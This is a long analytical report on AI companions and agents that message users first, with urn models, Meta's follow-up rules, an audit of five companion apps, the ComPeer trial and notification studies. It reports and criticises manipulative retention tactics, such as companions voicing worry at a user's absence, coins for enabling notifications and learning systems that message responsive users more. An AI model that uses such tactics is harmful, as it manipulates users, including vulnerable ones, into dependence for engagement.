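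The feedback in a loop like Pólya's also weakens over time, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills. Pemantle's survey includes the proof that the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that varies from urn to urn. Two friendships that began identically could thus end up with very different splits in who starts conversations because of a few early ones. After 100 conversations, if Anna starts one more, her chance of starting the next rises by less than one percentage point. By then she would look like someone with a fixed habit, and an experiment on long-established friendships might find almost no feedback even if feedback had created the imbalance.

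In a second interpretation of the urn, the chance of a colour rises because an observer is learning. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) explains that in Bayesian statistics the urn describes the growth of information, not a process that really changes over time, such as a spreading disease. Someone who sees Anna start five conversations in a row should expect her to start the sixth, because the first five are evidence about what she is like, even though starting them may not have changed her.

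Statisticians faced this ambiguity about a century ago in studies of accidents and disease. As Coly and colleagues recount, Greenwood and Yule in 1920 assumed that people differ in risk, while Eggenberger and Pólya in 1923 assumed that one event makes others more likely. Both assumptions led to the same distribution for the number of events, as William Feller pointed out in 1943. The two explanations still imply different results if someone intervenes, so Coly and colleagues are right about the distribution but go too far in calling the contrast between "true" and "false" contagion a false one.

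### Kinds of feedback that would leave traces

Pólya's urn gives exactly the same results as steady differences only because it assumes that each initiative has the same effect whoever takes it and that the effect never wears off. Coly and colleagues report that Pólya treated the two outcomes symmetrically to make the mathematics easier, but friendships need not be symmetrical. Anna might gain confidence each time she calls first, while Ben might feel after calling once that he has done his part. According to Heckman, repeated observations of the same people can reveal feedback if the two outcomes add different numbers of balls, provided nothing else changes the urn.

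In a version of the urn devised by Bernard Friedman, each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Pemantle gives the example of adding 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other, and the shares still even out in the long run. Similarly, if each call from Anna also made Ben slightly more inclined to call, perhaps because he felt he owed her one, even strong feedback would not keep the pair lopsided forever. Evening out might well take longer than any friendship lasts, but whether feedback produces persistent asymmetry, as Mollgaard and Mathiesen suggest it might, still depends on what the other person does.

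Heckman also describes an urn in which the balls added during a run are removed when the run ends, so only the current run matters. Most people would probably think of this version on seeing a curve plotted against run length, and it does leave evidence in the order of conversations.

Researchers could look for that trace by shuffling the order of conversations within each pair while holding fixed how many each person started. With steady differences or Pólya's urn, every order is equally likely, so the real curve should look like the shuffled ones. If the real curve fell more steeply, recent initiatives would predict the next one better than older ones do.

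A steeper curve still wouldn't prove feedback. In another of Heckman's urns, someone replaces some of the balls at random after each draw, whatever colour came out. Similarly, Anna might do all the calling during a term when Ben has exams, then share it equally with him over the summer. Her initiatives would bunch together without causing one another. In Heckman's employment data, the unmeasured differences between women did drift in this way, with those in one period less closely related to those in another the further apart the periods were.

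Comparing each person only with herself keeps lasting differences between people from being mistaken for feedback. Heckman warns that pooling people without allowing for their different tendencies creates a false link between past and present behaviour, and Mollgaard and Mathiesen's curve pools pairs in this way. But within-person comparisons need long records. With only two observations per person, the standard estimate can never be positive, even if the true effect is. The Danish data contain roughly 18 initiatives per link on average, so many pairs must have fewer, and a simple comparison within pairs could miss real feedback. Shuffling is less affected by this problem because the shuffled records are as short as the real ones.

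Heckman's results are also a reason not to dismiss feedback. The study followed 198 women aged 45 to 59 and 332 aged 30 to 44 from 1968 to 1974. In the older group, past employment made later employment more likely even after Heckman allowed for differences between women. In the younger group, the effect seemed weak. Differences between women mattered in both groups, and methods that handled them badly greatly exaggerated the effect of past work. Phone calls could be similar, with steady differences producing most of the fall in the curve and feedback producing the rest.

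### Changing who starts

Distinguishing Pólya's urn from steady differences requires something other than the pair's history to change who starts. Suppose Anna and Ben have each started six of their first twelve conversations. The urn began with three red and three black balls, so it now holds nine of each. Ben then loses his phone for two months and can only be reached on a borrowed one, so Anna has to start the next eight conversations.

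The two explanations give different predictions once Ben has a new phone. In the urn, Anna's eight initiatives have added eight red balls, so her chance of starting the next conversation is 17 in 26, or 65%. With steady differences, it is still 50%, because Ben couldn't have started those eight conversations, so they aren't evidence of who is more inclined to call. If Ben could have called too and Anna had still started all eight, both explanations would have predicted 65%, the urn because her calls made her more likely to call again, and steady differences because they were evidence of a tendency she already had.

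The disruption has to come from outside the relationship. A lost phone would work, but a quarrel or a serious illness could change how much each person wants to talk, and Anna might keep calling more often for that reason. Researchers would also need to observe the pair long enough to tell a temporary change from a permanent one. *Heterogeneity and Dynamic Dependence in Panel Analysis of Individual Behavior* (2022) applies a similar idea to employment, using Australian data from 2002 to 2009 to trace how it responded to a health shock. It concludes that experiencing an event can by itself have only temporary effects. If initiative worked the same way, Anna's share might stay high for a few weeks after Ben got his phone back and then return to half.

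Random assignment is better still, because researchers don't have to find a suitable accident. They could recruit pairs of friends and toss a coin to decide which friend starts every conversation for a month, then lift the rule and count how many conversations each friend starts in the following months. Because of the coin toss, the people told to start would be similar, on average, to the people told to wait. If those told to start still started more conversations after the rule ended, the likely cause would be that they had taken the initiative during the month.

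A negative result would be harder to interpret, because calling a friend on a researcher's instructions may not feel like taking the initiative. If calling once makes people likelier to call again only when they chose to call, the experiment might not show the effect. Randomising a chatbot's initiative is simpler, since its maker can let it start conversations with some users and not others, and researchers have already run such a trial. But that kind of trial measures how people respond when the other party starts, so it can't settle whether people who start conversations with their friends become more likely to do so again.

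## How AI companions decide to message first, and what limits them

An AI companion messages first according to settings its maker chose, so the reason can be looked up, unlike a person's reason for calling a friend. Some of these settings let one message lead to more.

### From trigger to reply

Cochinescu (2026), in *Perceived AGI*, distinguishes messages that a companion sends on a schedule from those it sends in response to an event, and treats a cap on the number of messages as a further choice. Cochinescu runs the companion app Anima Felix, which sends single unprompted messages, but has not reported their effect on users.

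An AI companion can message first at scheduled times or in response to an event, which can be something the user mentioned. A companion that has stored the date of a job interview, for example, can ask about it the next day. ComPeer, a research chatbot for peer support, plans some of its messages this way. A companion can also write when a set number of hours has passed since the last message.

The length of silence that triggers a message can determine whether the app interrupts a user's routine. If a user opens the app at nine every evening for a short chat, a timer set to 28 hours never goes off while the habit lasts. But a timer set to 20 hours goes off at five the next afternoon, four hours before the user would have opened the app. If the user answers each message at once instead of chatting at nine, the next message arrives at one in the afternoon the following day, and the one after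 that at nine in the morning the day after.

The companion now starts every conversation, so its initiative share has gone from 0 to 1, although the user is as inclined to open the app as ever. A usage log would show an unbroken run of conversations started by the companion, only because its timer is a few hours shorter than the user's usual gap between visits.

A silence timer, unlike a fixed schedule, can also create a feedback loop. A user who gets used to hearing from the companion may open the app less, and the longer silences then set off the timer more often. Event triggers depend on how much the user discloses, so a long talk about the coming week could create several triggers.

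After the trigger, the system checks whether the user may receive a message at all. If so, it writes one, usually with a language model that has access to earlier chats, and delivers it as a phone notification, a text or an item inside the app. A suggestion that waits in a tab doesn't count as messaging first, because it reaches only people who have already opened the app.

Finally, if the user replies, the system resets a silence timer, adds material to the companion's memory and may count the reply toward the user's eligibility for the next message. If the user doesn't reply, the system may stop or try again. Whether a companion is restrained or pushy depends mostly on the eligibility check and how the system handles silence, and Meta's rules cover both.

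### Meta's follow-up rule

Meta's rules for when chatbots that people build in its AI Studio could message first became public in July 2025, when Business Insider reported on training documents from Alignerr, a data-labelling company working for Meta. According to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*, a bot could write first only to someone who had sent at least five messages within 14 days. It could send one follow-up and, if the user ignored it, nothing more.

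The documents also required follow-ups to fit the bot's personality and draw on earlier conversations. One sample asked whether the user had found any new favourite soundtracks. Freelance reviewers simulated such messages with an internal Meta tool and rated them. According to Engadget, the tone had to stay positive, and bots had to avoid sensitive topics unless the user had raised them. That exception is broad for companion bots. A user who has talked to a bot about loneliness has already raised the topic, so the bot may bring it up when it messages first.

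The five-message threshold makes the system's follow-ups depend on how active a user has already been, so comparing users who receive them with users who don't can give a misleading picture of their effect. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users open the app on 20 days a month, the other 700 open it on two, and only the frequent users send enough messages to qualify. People who receive follow-ups will then use the app on ten times as many days as people who don't, even if the follow-ups have no effect, because the threshold selects frequent users.

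A Meta spokesperson said that the AI would send a follow-up only if the user had first initiated the conversation. The published accounts leave open whether a user's reply to one follow-up allows the AI to send another, which would permit a loop. If each follow-up instead requires a new conversation started by the user, the AI can never start two conversations in a row and can start at most half of them.

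But it could also mean that the user only has to have started the exchange once, at the beginning. Replies would then count towards the five messages, and the companion could extend its own permission to write by prompting them. Suppose a user sends six messages on one day and never opens the app unprompted again, while the companion writes every six days. If the user answers each time with three messages, the previous 14 days always contain at least six, so the companion can go on writing indefinitely and its share climbs towards 1. If the user answers with two, the count drops to four on day 18 and the follow-ups stop.

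This would be a limited loop. A user's replies allow the companion to keep messaging first, but they don't make it do so more often, because the threshold only determines whether it is allowed to. A user who sends 500 messages a fortnight is no more eligible than one who sends five.

TechCentral.ie describes the time limit differently, with follow-ups stopping 14 days after the first interaction. Under that version, no loop could last beyond two weeks. Long-standing users would also be excluded, whereas a rolling 14-day window keeps the most regular users eligible.

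The cut-off after one ignored message is probably the most protective part of the rule. Someone taking a break may get one message and can end the contact by ignoring it. A bot limited only by the threshold could keep writing for up to two weeks after the user's last message, when someone trying to cut down might find it hardest to stay away.

It is less clear what happened to these features. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) reports that Meta confirmed the test, but it was uncertain whether users were already seeing the messages. Meta also declined to tell Business Insider which of the features were public. A later Meta help page, *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, says that under-18s can chat with the general assistant, Meta AI, but not with AI characters. It doesn't mention follow-ups. The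 thresholds of July 2025 are therefore best read as the rules of a test. Meta's newer product for unprompted contact, a personal agent called Muse, works differently.

### Five companion apps

According to documents that Engadget quotes, Meta's aim for the follow-ups was to improve "re-engagement and user retention". Dedicated companion apps have the same aim and use more tools to achieve it. Rauh and colleagues audited Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, the five apps with the most users among those that simulate relationships and allow a good deal of customisation. One researcher followed a script on a factory-reset phone, from creating an account to cancelling a paid subscription, and others annotated the recordings. The researchers also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours, recorded any notifications, then reopened it and sent a message.

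The audit was published in May 2026 and describes the apps as they were in November 2025.

| Practice | Apps in which the audit found it |
|---|---|
| Nudging users to come back regularly, in some form | All five |
| In-app currency for the first use each day | Three: Replika, Linky and Paradot |
| In-app currency for switching notifications on | Two: Linky and Paradot |
| Proactive notifications | Present, with no count by app |
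| Worry expressed when the user has been away | Present, with no count by app |

The last two rows are less exact because Rauh and colleagues mention these practices as examples of how the apps without a daily reward, HiWaifu and Nomi, still get people to return. They don't specify which app did what, so the audit isn't evidence that all five apps message first, or that all five act worried.

Only some of these practices involve the companion messaging first. If Replika's daily reward brings someone back, the log records a conversation that the user started, even though the reward prompted it. A rise in user-started conversations after a company adds rewards would therefore be poor evidence of growing attachment. HiWaifu shows a pop-up suggesting similar characters whenever the user closes a chat, which prolongs a visit already under way. Replika keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly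 did while the user was away, which gives people something to come back to even if the character sends no message.

Offering users coins to switch on notifications affects whether a companion's messages are delivered. A user who accepts may have agreed to the messages only for the coins. The audit also found apps with notifications switched on by default. In either case, receiving a companion's messages doesn't show that the user wanted them.

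Linky was the most insistent of the five, sending large volumes of unsolicited messages. It also lets human users message one another, and neither the researchers nor users could always tell whether a notification came from a person or an AI character. Automatic texts in the Danish phone logs were similarly hard to distinguish from messages from friends.

The audit can't show whether an app writes more often to people who reply, or stops writing to people who don't, because the accounts were new and the longest planned absence was 25 hours. Knowing this would settle whether a companion's messages lead to more of its messages. Researchers outside the companies could learn some of it by running many accounts for several months, answering every message on some and none on others.

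### Learning from responses

A notification system can try different messages, record what people do next, and send more of whatever works, instead of relying on fixed thresholds. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) describes how the language-learning app Duolingo does this for its daily practice reminders. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the payoffs. Here the options are differently worded reminders, and the payoff is whether the user completes a lesson within two hours.

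Two complications give the algorithm its name. Some reminders are "asleep" for some users, because a message praising a run of daily practice makes no sense for someone who hasn't practised for days. Reminders also go stale when people see them repeatedly and recover after a rest. The algorithm deals with both as follows:

1. It lists the reminders that suit this user today.
2. It gives each one a score, which compares how often people practised after receiving it with how often they practised when they could have received it but got a different one. If the rates are 10.3% and 10%, the score is 0.3/10, or 3%.
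3. It subtracts a penalty for recent use. The penalty is γ × 0.5^(d/h), where d is the number of days since this user last saw the reminder, γ is the largest possible penalty and h is the number of days it takes for the penalty to halve.
4. It picks a reminder at random, with the odds tilted towards high scores. The probability of each is proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is the score after the penalty and a smaller τ tilts the odds more steeply.
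5. It records whether the user practised and updates the scores.

Suppose reminder A scores 3% and the user saw it yesterday, while reminder B scores 1.5% and the user saw it 30 days ago. A recency penalty that starts at 2 percentage points and halves every ten days lowers A to about 1.1% and B to 1.25%. The system is now slightly more likely to send B, although A works better on average. The random choice in step 4 lets the system keep collecting evidence about reminders that currently look weak.

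In a live test, the algorithm raised Duolingo's daily active users by 0.5% and new-user retention by 2%. The comparison group also received reminders, so these figures measure the gain from better wording. The effect of sending reminders at all could be much larger.

Duolingo's algorithm chooses what to send. The same approach could learn when to write if the options were times of day, and whom to write to if one option were to send nothing. In a companion, this could create a feedback loop that Meta's on-off threshold prevents. When a user replied, the system would message them more often, and the extra messages would bring more replies to learn from. It would also write less to people who ignore it, so the gap between users in how many messages they receive would grow, much like the gap between pairs of friends in Pólya's urn.

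Whether the system keeps messaging a user then depends on what its maker counts as success. If success means a conversation within two hours of the message, a user who answers in the afternoon instead of opening the app in the evening counts as a success every day, even though the message only replaced a conversation the user would have started. Comparing total use on days with and without a message would show no benefit, and the system might stop messaging this user. A company that wants the most use from the fewest messages has reason to prefer the second measure, but the first is easier to collect.

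It doesn't seem to be publicly known whether any companion company uses such an algorithm. Accounts of Meta's test describe fixed thresholds, and over a day or so of silence an outside auditor could hardly tell a learning system from a schedule. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a related feature, though not one for companionship, with the words "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation". Pulse researches topics for the user and delivers updates based on earlier chats, connected apps such as a calendar, and the user's feedback on what was useful. Users have more say when they tell a system what is useful than when it infers this from how quickly they reply.

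### Personal agents that write first

By December 2026, unprompted messages had spread beyond companion apps. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced dots, agents inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company began letting some US subscribers text with their dot through their phone's ordinary messaging service a month later, and a dot "will also text you proactively" with updates that may be relevant.

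On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots from its most expensive plans to ChatGPT Plus, and to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes setting up a dot with a few taps and, without further input, receiving notifications about things it had detected. Ortiz had been sceptical of agents but was persuaded.

Dots do open conversations, but unlike a companion's "how was your day?", their texts usually contain something the user might need, and the user can read them and move on.

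Muse, which Meta launched in the US in September 2026, is a more mixed case. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that people message in its own app or in WhatsApp. It remembers details they mentioned once and makes suggestions unprompted. It also continues with tasks after the user closes the app, and contacts them again when something changes or when it needs approval, for example before making a purchase. A request for approval may well come after a long silence, and strictly speaking it counts as messaging first. But because the user set the task, it is more like a colleague reporting back than a friend getting in touch.

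Muse's suggestions are harder to classify. iClarified's *Meta Launches Muse, a Personal AI Agent That Handles Everyday Tasks* (2026) places them in an Ideas tab, where users would see them only if they went to look. If Muse also sends them as WhatsApp messages, they would count as messaging first. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* mentions a setting that lets users choose how proactive Muse should be.

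Neither product is designed as a companion, but the UK survey by Kirk and colleagues found that most people who turn to AI for company use general-purpose systems. Muse also shares several features with companion apps. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) compares its interface to a text thread and notes that users can name their agent, give it an avatar and customise how it communicates. Someone who already confides in an agent may not clearly distinguish a question about a dinner party from one about how they are feeling.

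The agents also face a limit that canned notifications don't, which is the cost of computing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that dots started on the top plan partly because they need a lot of computing power. An agent that reads someone's email before deciding whether to write costs money even when it sends nothing. That gives a company selling flat-rate subscriptions some reason to hold back, though less as models get cheaper. OpenAI credits efficiency gains for the December expansion.

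OpenAI limits dots to eligible users aged 18 and older, according to its notes, and ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives the same minimum age for Muse.

### What the laws cover

Legislators have mostly regulated conversations that are already under way. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI where a reasonable person might be misled, and requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours of continuous use. The law does not address messages that the chatbot sends first. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use.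 This requirement might have covered some notifications, but legislators removed it before the final vote.

A three-hour reminder does little to limit repeated short chats that the companion starts. Someone who answers six messages a day and chats for 20 minutes each time spends two hours with the companion without triggering the reminder.

Under New York's law, a system must ask unprompted questions about emotions to count as an AI companion, but the law doesn't restrict those questions. A company could message a user every hour and comply, as long as it tells users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that, and has a protocol for suicidal thoughts.

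Washington State's House Bill 2225, as introduced in January 2026, would require operators to take reasonable measures to keep companion chatbots from using manipulative engagement techniques on minors, including reminding or prompting them to return for emotional support or companionship. Many system-started messages do almost exactly that. The bill would still allow a message about a soundtrack, and it wouldn't protect adults.

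China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft bars providers from designing services to replace social contact or induce dependence, requires a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and forbids companionship services from obstructing users who want to leave. It has no specific rule on services messaging users first. The ban on designing for dependence could cover such messages, but a regulator would have to show their purpose. Internal documents about "retention" would not settle whether the company wanted users to become dependent or only to keep coming back.

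The EU's AI Act also has no rule on who starts a conversation. It requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, and it bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age where these distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An afternoon greeting would rarely meet that test by itself. An older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, generally requires consent before a company sends direct marketing by electronic mail, which includes texts. It is unclear whether "I was thinking about you" from a paid companion counts as marketing, because the message brings a customer back to the product without advertising anything.

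Cochinescu proposes a stricter standard than any of these laws. Under this standard, users should be able to limit how often a companion writes or stop it from writing first, and a companion whose proactive contact cannot be switched off should not be deployed.

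## What users start themselves when the companion also messages first

Testing whether a companion's messages lead users to start fewer or more conversations requires giving some people a companion that messages first and others the same companion without that ability, then counting who starts each conversation. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *ComPeer* with 24 university students in China who were under stress, mostly from coursework and exams.

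### How ComPeer decides when to write

ComPeer is a chatbot that plays a fellow student, with a personality, hobbies and a degree subject that the user can choose. It appears as a contact in QQ, a Chinese messaging app, and runs on the language model GPT-4. It plans and sends its messages as follows:

1. At midnight, the model goes through the previous day's conversations and answers three questions: whether something upset the user, whether the user faces a difficulty, and what the user plans to do next. It then drafts a timetable for the day from these answers, the weather and the character's invented life. One entry might be to ask about a presentation at nine in the morning, and another to read a science fiction novel at eight in the evening.
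2. During the day, the model searches each conversation for an event once the user has been silent for five minutes. An event can be poor health, a bad feeling, a challenge or a plan. The model picks a time later that day to bring it up. If a user mentions at 4:25 p.m. that they feel tired and may have a cold, ComPeer might schedule a message for 8:30.
3. When the time comes, the model rates the event's importance from 0 to 1, and the software draws a random number in the same range. It sends a message only if the importance is higher, so an event rated 0.6 has a 60% chance. The user's worries rate higher than the character's dinner plans.
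4. If the user hasn't answered the last message, the software holds back any others for three hours.

Liu and colleagues added these restraints after an early version sent 6.6 messages a day and testers found it exhausting to keep up. In the experiment, ComPeer sent about 2.4 a day.

This design could produce a feedback loop, because each conversation can add an event to the timetable and answering a message lifts the three-hour pause. Liu and colleagues noticed that when busy participants asked for fewer messages, the system could send the next one because the request counted as a reply. They don't report whether the number of messages grew from day to day, which would have shown whether a loop developed.

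### More conversations in total

Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 12 students to ComPeer and 12 to a version that had the same memory and reply style but could not start conversations. The table shows averages per person over the seven days.

| | ComPeer | Reactive version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening messages from the chatbot | 16.83 | 0 |
| System-started conversations | 11.92 | 0 |
| User-started conversations | 7.83 | 10.58 |
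| All conversations | 19.75 | 10.58 |

Students answered about 71% of ComPeer's opening messages, and its initiative share was 0.60. They had nearly twice as many conversations as the control group. In about 122 of the 144 possible pairings of a ComPeer user with a control user, the ComPeer user had more conversations (U = 122, p = 0.004). If the messages had only replaced conversations that users would have started, the two groups' totals would have been about the same.

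The chatbot's messages may still have replaced some conversations that users would have started, because ComPeer users started an average of 2.75 fewer conversations than the control group. Taken at face value, that is about one fewer user-started conversation for every four the chatbot started. But Liu and colleagues don't test this difference. Their reported means and standard deviations give a t of about 1.5 and a p of about 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.6 fewer user-started conversations to 1.1 more. These results are approximate because the test works best with bell-shaped data and the control group's counts were heavily skewed.

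### Why the gap is hard to interpret

Liu and colleagues asked everyone to talk to their chatbot at least once a day, which is a bigger problem than the small sample. Students with the reactive version could do this only by starting a conversation, so each had to start at least seven. Those with ComPeer could reply to its messages instead.

Suppose a student would freely start a conversation on four days out of seven. With the reactive version, she has to start one on the other three days too, making seven. With ComPeer, she starts four and answers a message on each of the other days. She therefore starts three fewer conversations with ComPeer, a slightly larger difference than the experiment found, even though its messages haven't discouraged her from starting any.

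The control group averaged 10.58, only about three and a half above the required minimum. Its counts were also skewed, as we'd expect if many students did little more than required and a few talked far more. So the requirement probably makes crowding out look larger than it was. Without it, ComPeer's users might have started as many conversations as the control group, or more.

The way Liu and colleagues counted conversations may have had the opposite effect. They treated a conversation as over after five minutes without a message from the user. Suppose ComPeer asks how an exam went, the student answers, and ten minutes later she adds something. Her second message counts as a new conversation that she started. With a cut-off of a few hours, the whole exchange would count as one conversation started by ComPeer. Short pauses would inflate the control group's figure too, but ComPeer's users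 had more conversations to split, and the chatbot had started some of the conversations credited to them.

Liu and colleagues gave ComPeer to all 24 students the following week. This could have provided a better comparison, because each member of the control group had now spent a week with each version under the same daily requirement. But for that week, Liu and colleagues report only students' interview comments, not how many conversations they started. Five former control users said they talked to the chatbot more at first and then less, and one of them blamed its repetitive messages. If that was typical, a one-week trial may overstate how many conversations a proactive companion adds over a longer period.

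In a third week, Liu and colleagues left ComPeer running without telling participants whether to continue or stop. Sixteen of the 24 kept using it, for two to seven days. This was the only week without a daily requirement, so it is the best evidence that many of the students wanted to talk to it. But nobody had the reactive version by then, so we can't know how many would have kept using a chatbot that never messaged first. ComPeer was also still sending messages, and someone who answered two of them out of politeness could count as a continuing user.

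### Relief and care

Liu and colleagues did not measure dependence, though they warn that frequent chats and a strong relationship could lead to it. The closest evidence is three daily ratings of how students saw the relationship, including whether chatting had deepened it and whether they would turn to the chatbot when in trouble. Students with ComPeer had almost twice as many conversations over the week, but the groups' average ratings did not differ significantly on any of the three.

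Stress fell in both groups, from 24.45 to 19.75 on a 40-point scale with ComPeer and from 23.54 to 17.17 with the reactive version. The difference between the groups was not significant. No group went without a chatbot, so the fall might have had other causes, such as exams ending.

The case that ComPeer's messages helped rests on how ratings changed from day to day. Each evening, students rated from 1 to 7 whether they felt relieved when they talked to the chatbot. Both groups averaged 4.77 over the week, but ratings rose by 0.122 points a day with ComPeer and fell by 0.024 a day with the reactive version, a significant difference (p = 0.02). According to the fitted lines, ComPeer's users started the week less relieved than the other group (about 4.4 versus 4.8) and ended it more relieved (about 5.1 versus 4.7).

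The p-value also makes the result look more secure than it is. The published statistics match a test on 14 numbers, each group's average for each of the seven days. Such a test doesn't account for how much individual students differed, and with 12 in a group, two or three people whose mood improved could produce much of the trend.

Over the week, ComPeer's users became less convinced that it spared no effort to help them. Their ratings fell by 0.146 points a day, compared with 0.023 in the control group. Liu and colleagues suggest that people got used to the unprompted support. One student said that ComPeer's care had become "something I take for granted" and that he felt less cared for than at the beginning.

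He may have stopped noticing the messages and would hardly miss them. Or he may have come to count on them and would feel a day without one as a loss, as the user who waits does. Kirk and colleagues' group whose liking fell while their wanting rose would also describe their experience as he did. A separation measure like theirs could have distinguished these possibilities.

The subject of ComPeer's messages also mattered, though less clearly. Of its 202 opening messages, 124 were about the character's invented day and 78 were about the user. Students rated messages about themselves 5.60 out of 7 on average and messages about the character 4.95, a difference that fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.09). Several said the character's constant studying made them feel worse about their own, but seven said its talk of hobbies and entertainment made them more engaged. Messages unrelated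 to the user's needs can therefore still keep a conversation going.

### Later trials vary something else

Later chatbot trials have mostly not examined who starts the conversations. In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) gave 12 graduate students a productivity coach that checked in every morning about their plans and every evening about how the day had gone. The students used two versions for a week each, and both versions started the conversations. There were 336 conversations, exactly two per student per day. The schedule fixed that count, so the count can't show whether the students would have started more or fewer conversations without the check-ins.

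Trials of chatbot companionship have the same gap. Fang and colleagues varied the chatbot's voice and the type of conversation, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games.

The closest large experiment concerns suggestions shown after users open an app. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *ICEBREAKER for Conversational Agents* that about 20% of the people who open a very large chatbot product leave without starting a conversation. Their system for reaching these people summarises a user's past chats, picks out interests the user is likely to return to, and offers a few opening questions based on them. Someone who has asked about anime might see a question about this year's conventions. Unlike ComPeer, the system learns from its own results by periodically retraining on signals of what users respond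 to.

These suggestions aren't initiatives, but they show how far prompting can change what people start. Zheng and colleagues tested the system for more than a month against the suggestions the product already used. The share of suggestions that people clicked rose by 9.4%. Conversations per user rose by only 0.16%, the share of users who started a conversation by 0.13%, and the number of days on which people used the product by 0.18%. (The paper's abstract gives some of these gains as percentages ten times too large. Its results table gives them per thousand.)

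Clicks on suggestions rose 9.4% but total conversations rose only 0.16%, which suggests that many of the extra clicks replaced conversations people would have started anyway. Every extra click could have added a conversation only if suggestions had started fewer than 2% of conversations to begin with. Zheng and colleagues don't give that share. If it was 10%, more than four fifths of the extra clicks led to conversations that would have happened without them. Both groups saw suggestions of some kind, so the test can't show how people would behave with none.

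### Notifications from a drinking app

Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023), in *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, compared sending a notification with sending none in Drink Less, an app that helps heavy drinkers in the UK cut down. At 8 p.m. on each of their first 30 days, 349 new users had a 60% chance of receiving a notification. Half of the notifications asked them to complete their mood and drinks diary, and the rest came from a set of 30 new messages about how the app could help.

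Because chance decided every evening afresh, the same people supplied both sides of the comparison. The table shows how often they opened the app.

| | Within an hour | Within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual notification | 13.1% | 34.2% |
| New notification | 12.2% | 35.1% |
| No notification | 3.6% | 28.0% |

A notification made people about 3.5 times as likely to open the app in the next hour, but only about 1.3 times as likely to open it by the following evening. Part of the drop is because more people open an app in a day than in an hour. The rest is because notifications replaced a few later visits. For every 100 notifications, about nine extra people opened the app within the hour but only about seven over the full day, since the other two or so would have opened it later anyway.

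Roughly a quarter of the immediate response was therefore use that happened earlier than it otherwise would have. This figure may overstate the loss of unprompted use, because some of those people may have opened the app in the evening and then returned at their usual time. It is close to the one conversation in four that ComPeer's messages seemed to replace, but the ComPeer figure is so uncertain that the match could easily be a coincidence.

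The 24-hour comparison can't detect effects that build up over weeks. For example, users might gradually stop opening the app on their own initiative because they expect a notification. Bell and colleagues also assigned separate groups to a fixed notification policy for the whole month. Users who never received notifications opened the app a median of 6 times, compared with 10.5 times for those who received one every morning. The first group's visits were all unprompted, but the second group's total included both prompted and unprompted visits, so the totals don't show whether people who received notifications opened the app less often on their own initiative.

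Half of the users who got no notifications had stopped using the app after 7 days, and half of those who got one every morning had stopped after 11. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.42 across all the groups). Bell and colleagues had planned for 400 people in each of these two groups but ended up with 97 and 120, too few to detect anything but a large effect. Their conclusion that regular notifications didn't increase use over the month is therefore too strong.

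Bell and colleagues' public data could better show whether notifications crowd out unprompted visits. If they do, users who have just received several should be less likely to open the app on an evening without one. This could be tested in the group randomized again each evening, where some users happened to receive notifications several days in a row and others received none. Bell and colleagues did test whether a notification works less well the day after another, and found little sign of it (ratio 0.95, confidence interval 0.66 to 1.37). But that doesn't rule out crowding out, because notifications could keep working just as well while unprompted visits became rarer.

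Drink Less also differs from a companion in ways that affect how its results apply to companions. Users have little reason to reopen the app once they have filled in the day's diary, but a conversation has no such natural end. A companion's message also starts the chat itself, rather than reminding the user to do a chore. Students using ComPeer answered 71% of its messages, though they had agreed to talk to it every day.

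### What happens over a year

Crowding out may take far longer to appear than these trials lasted. Meta's *Notifications* (2023) describes an experiment in which Facebook sent some users only a few notifications and kept this up for a year. Their use was lower at first, but it gradually recovered and by the end of the year exceeded that of people who received the usual number. Meta's analysts attribute this to a rise in "organic usage", meaning visits that no notification prompted.

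This is the most direct evidence that a system's messages can reduce what users start themselves. But it comes from Facebook's own analysts, who gave no figures for the size of the change, and Facebook's notifications are usually about other people. The cause is also unclear. Users may have come to rely on frequent notifications instead of checking the app, or the notifications may have annoyed them into avoiding it. Even so, the experiment shows how a short trial can mislead, since its results after one week would have suggested that fewer notifications simply meant less use.

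Instagram's experience was similar. The app had been choosing notifications by how likely people were to click on them. According to Meta (2022), its engineers then began to choose notifications that would cause additional use, and could send substantially fewer with no fall in engagement. Many of the notifications they dropped must have gone to people who would have opened the app anyway. A companion company that counts replies as successes could likewise credit its messages for conversations that users would have started themselves.

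In *Why Are Smartphones Disruptive*, 37 people wore cameras that recorded 1,130 occasions of phone use. They started 89% of these without a notification, which the researchers attribute to routines that people develop over time. A companion's messages could therefore affect user-started conversations most by changing whether users form such a routine.

### Whether prompts prevent a habit

Psychologists call a behaviour a habit when a person does it almost automatically in response to a familiar cue, such as reaching for a toothbrush after breakfast. *Beyond self-tracking and reminders* (Stawarz, Cox and Blandford, 2015) reports a four-week study comparing ways to encourage new habits. Reminders helped people repeat a behaviour but hindered it from becoming a habit. Cues tied to an event in the person's day made the behaviour more automatic.

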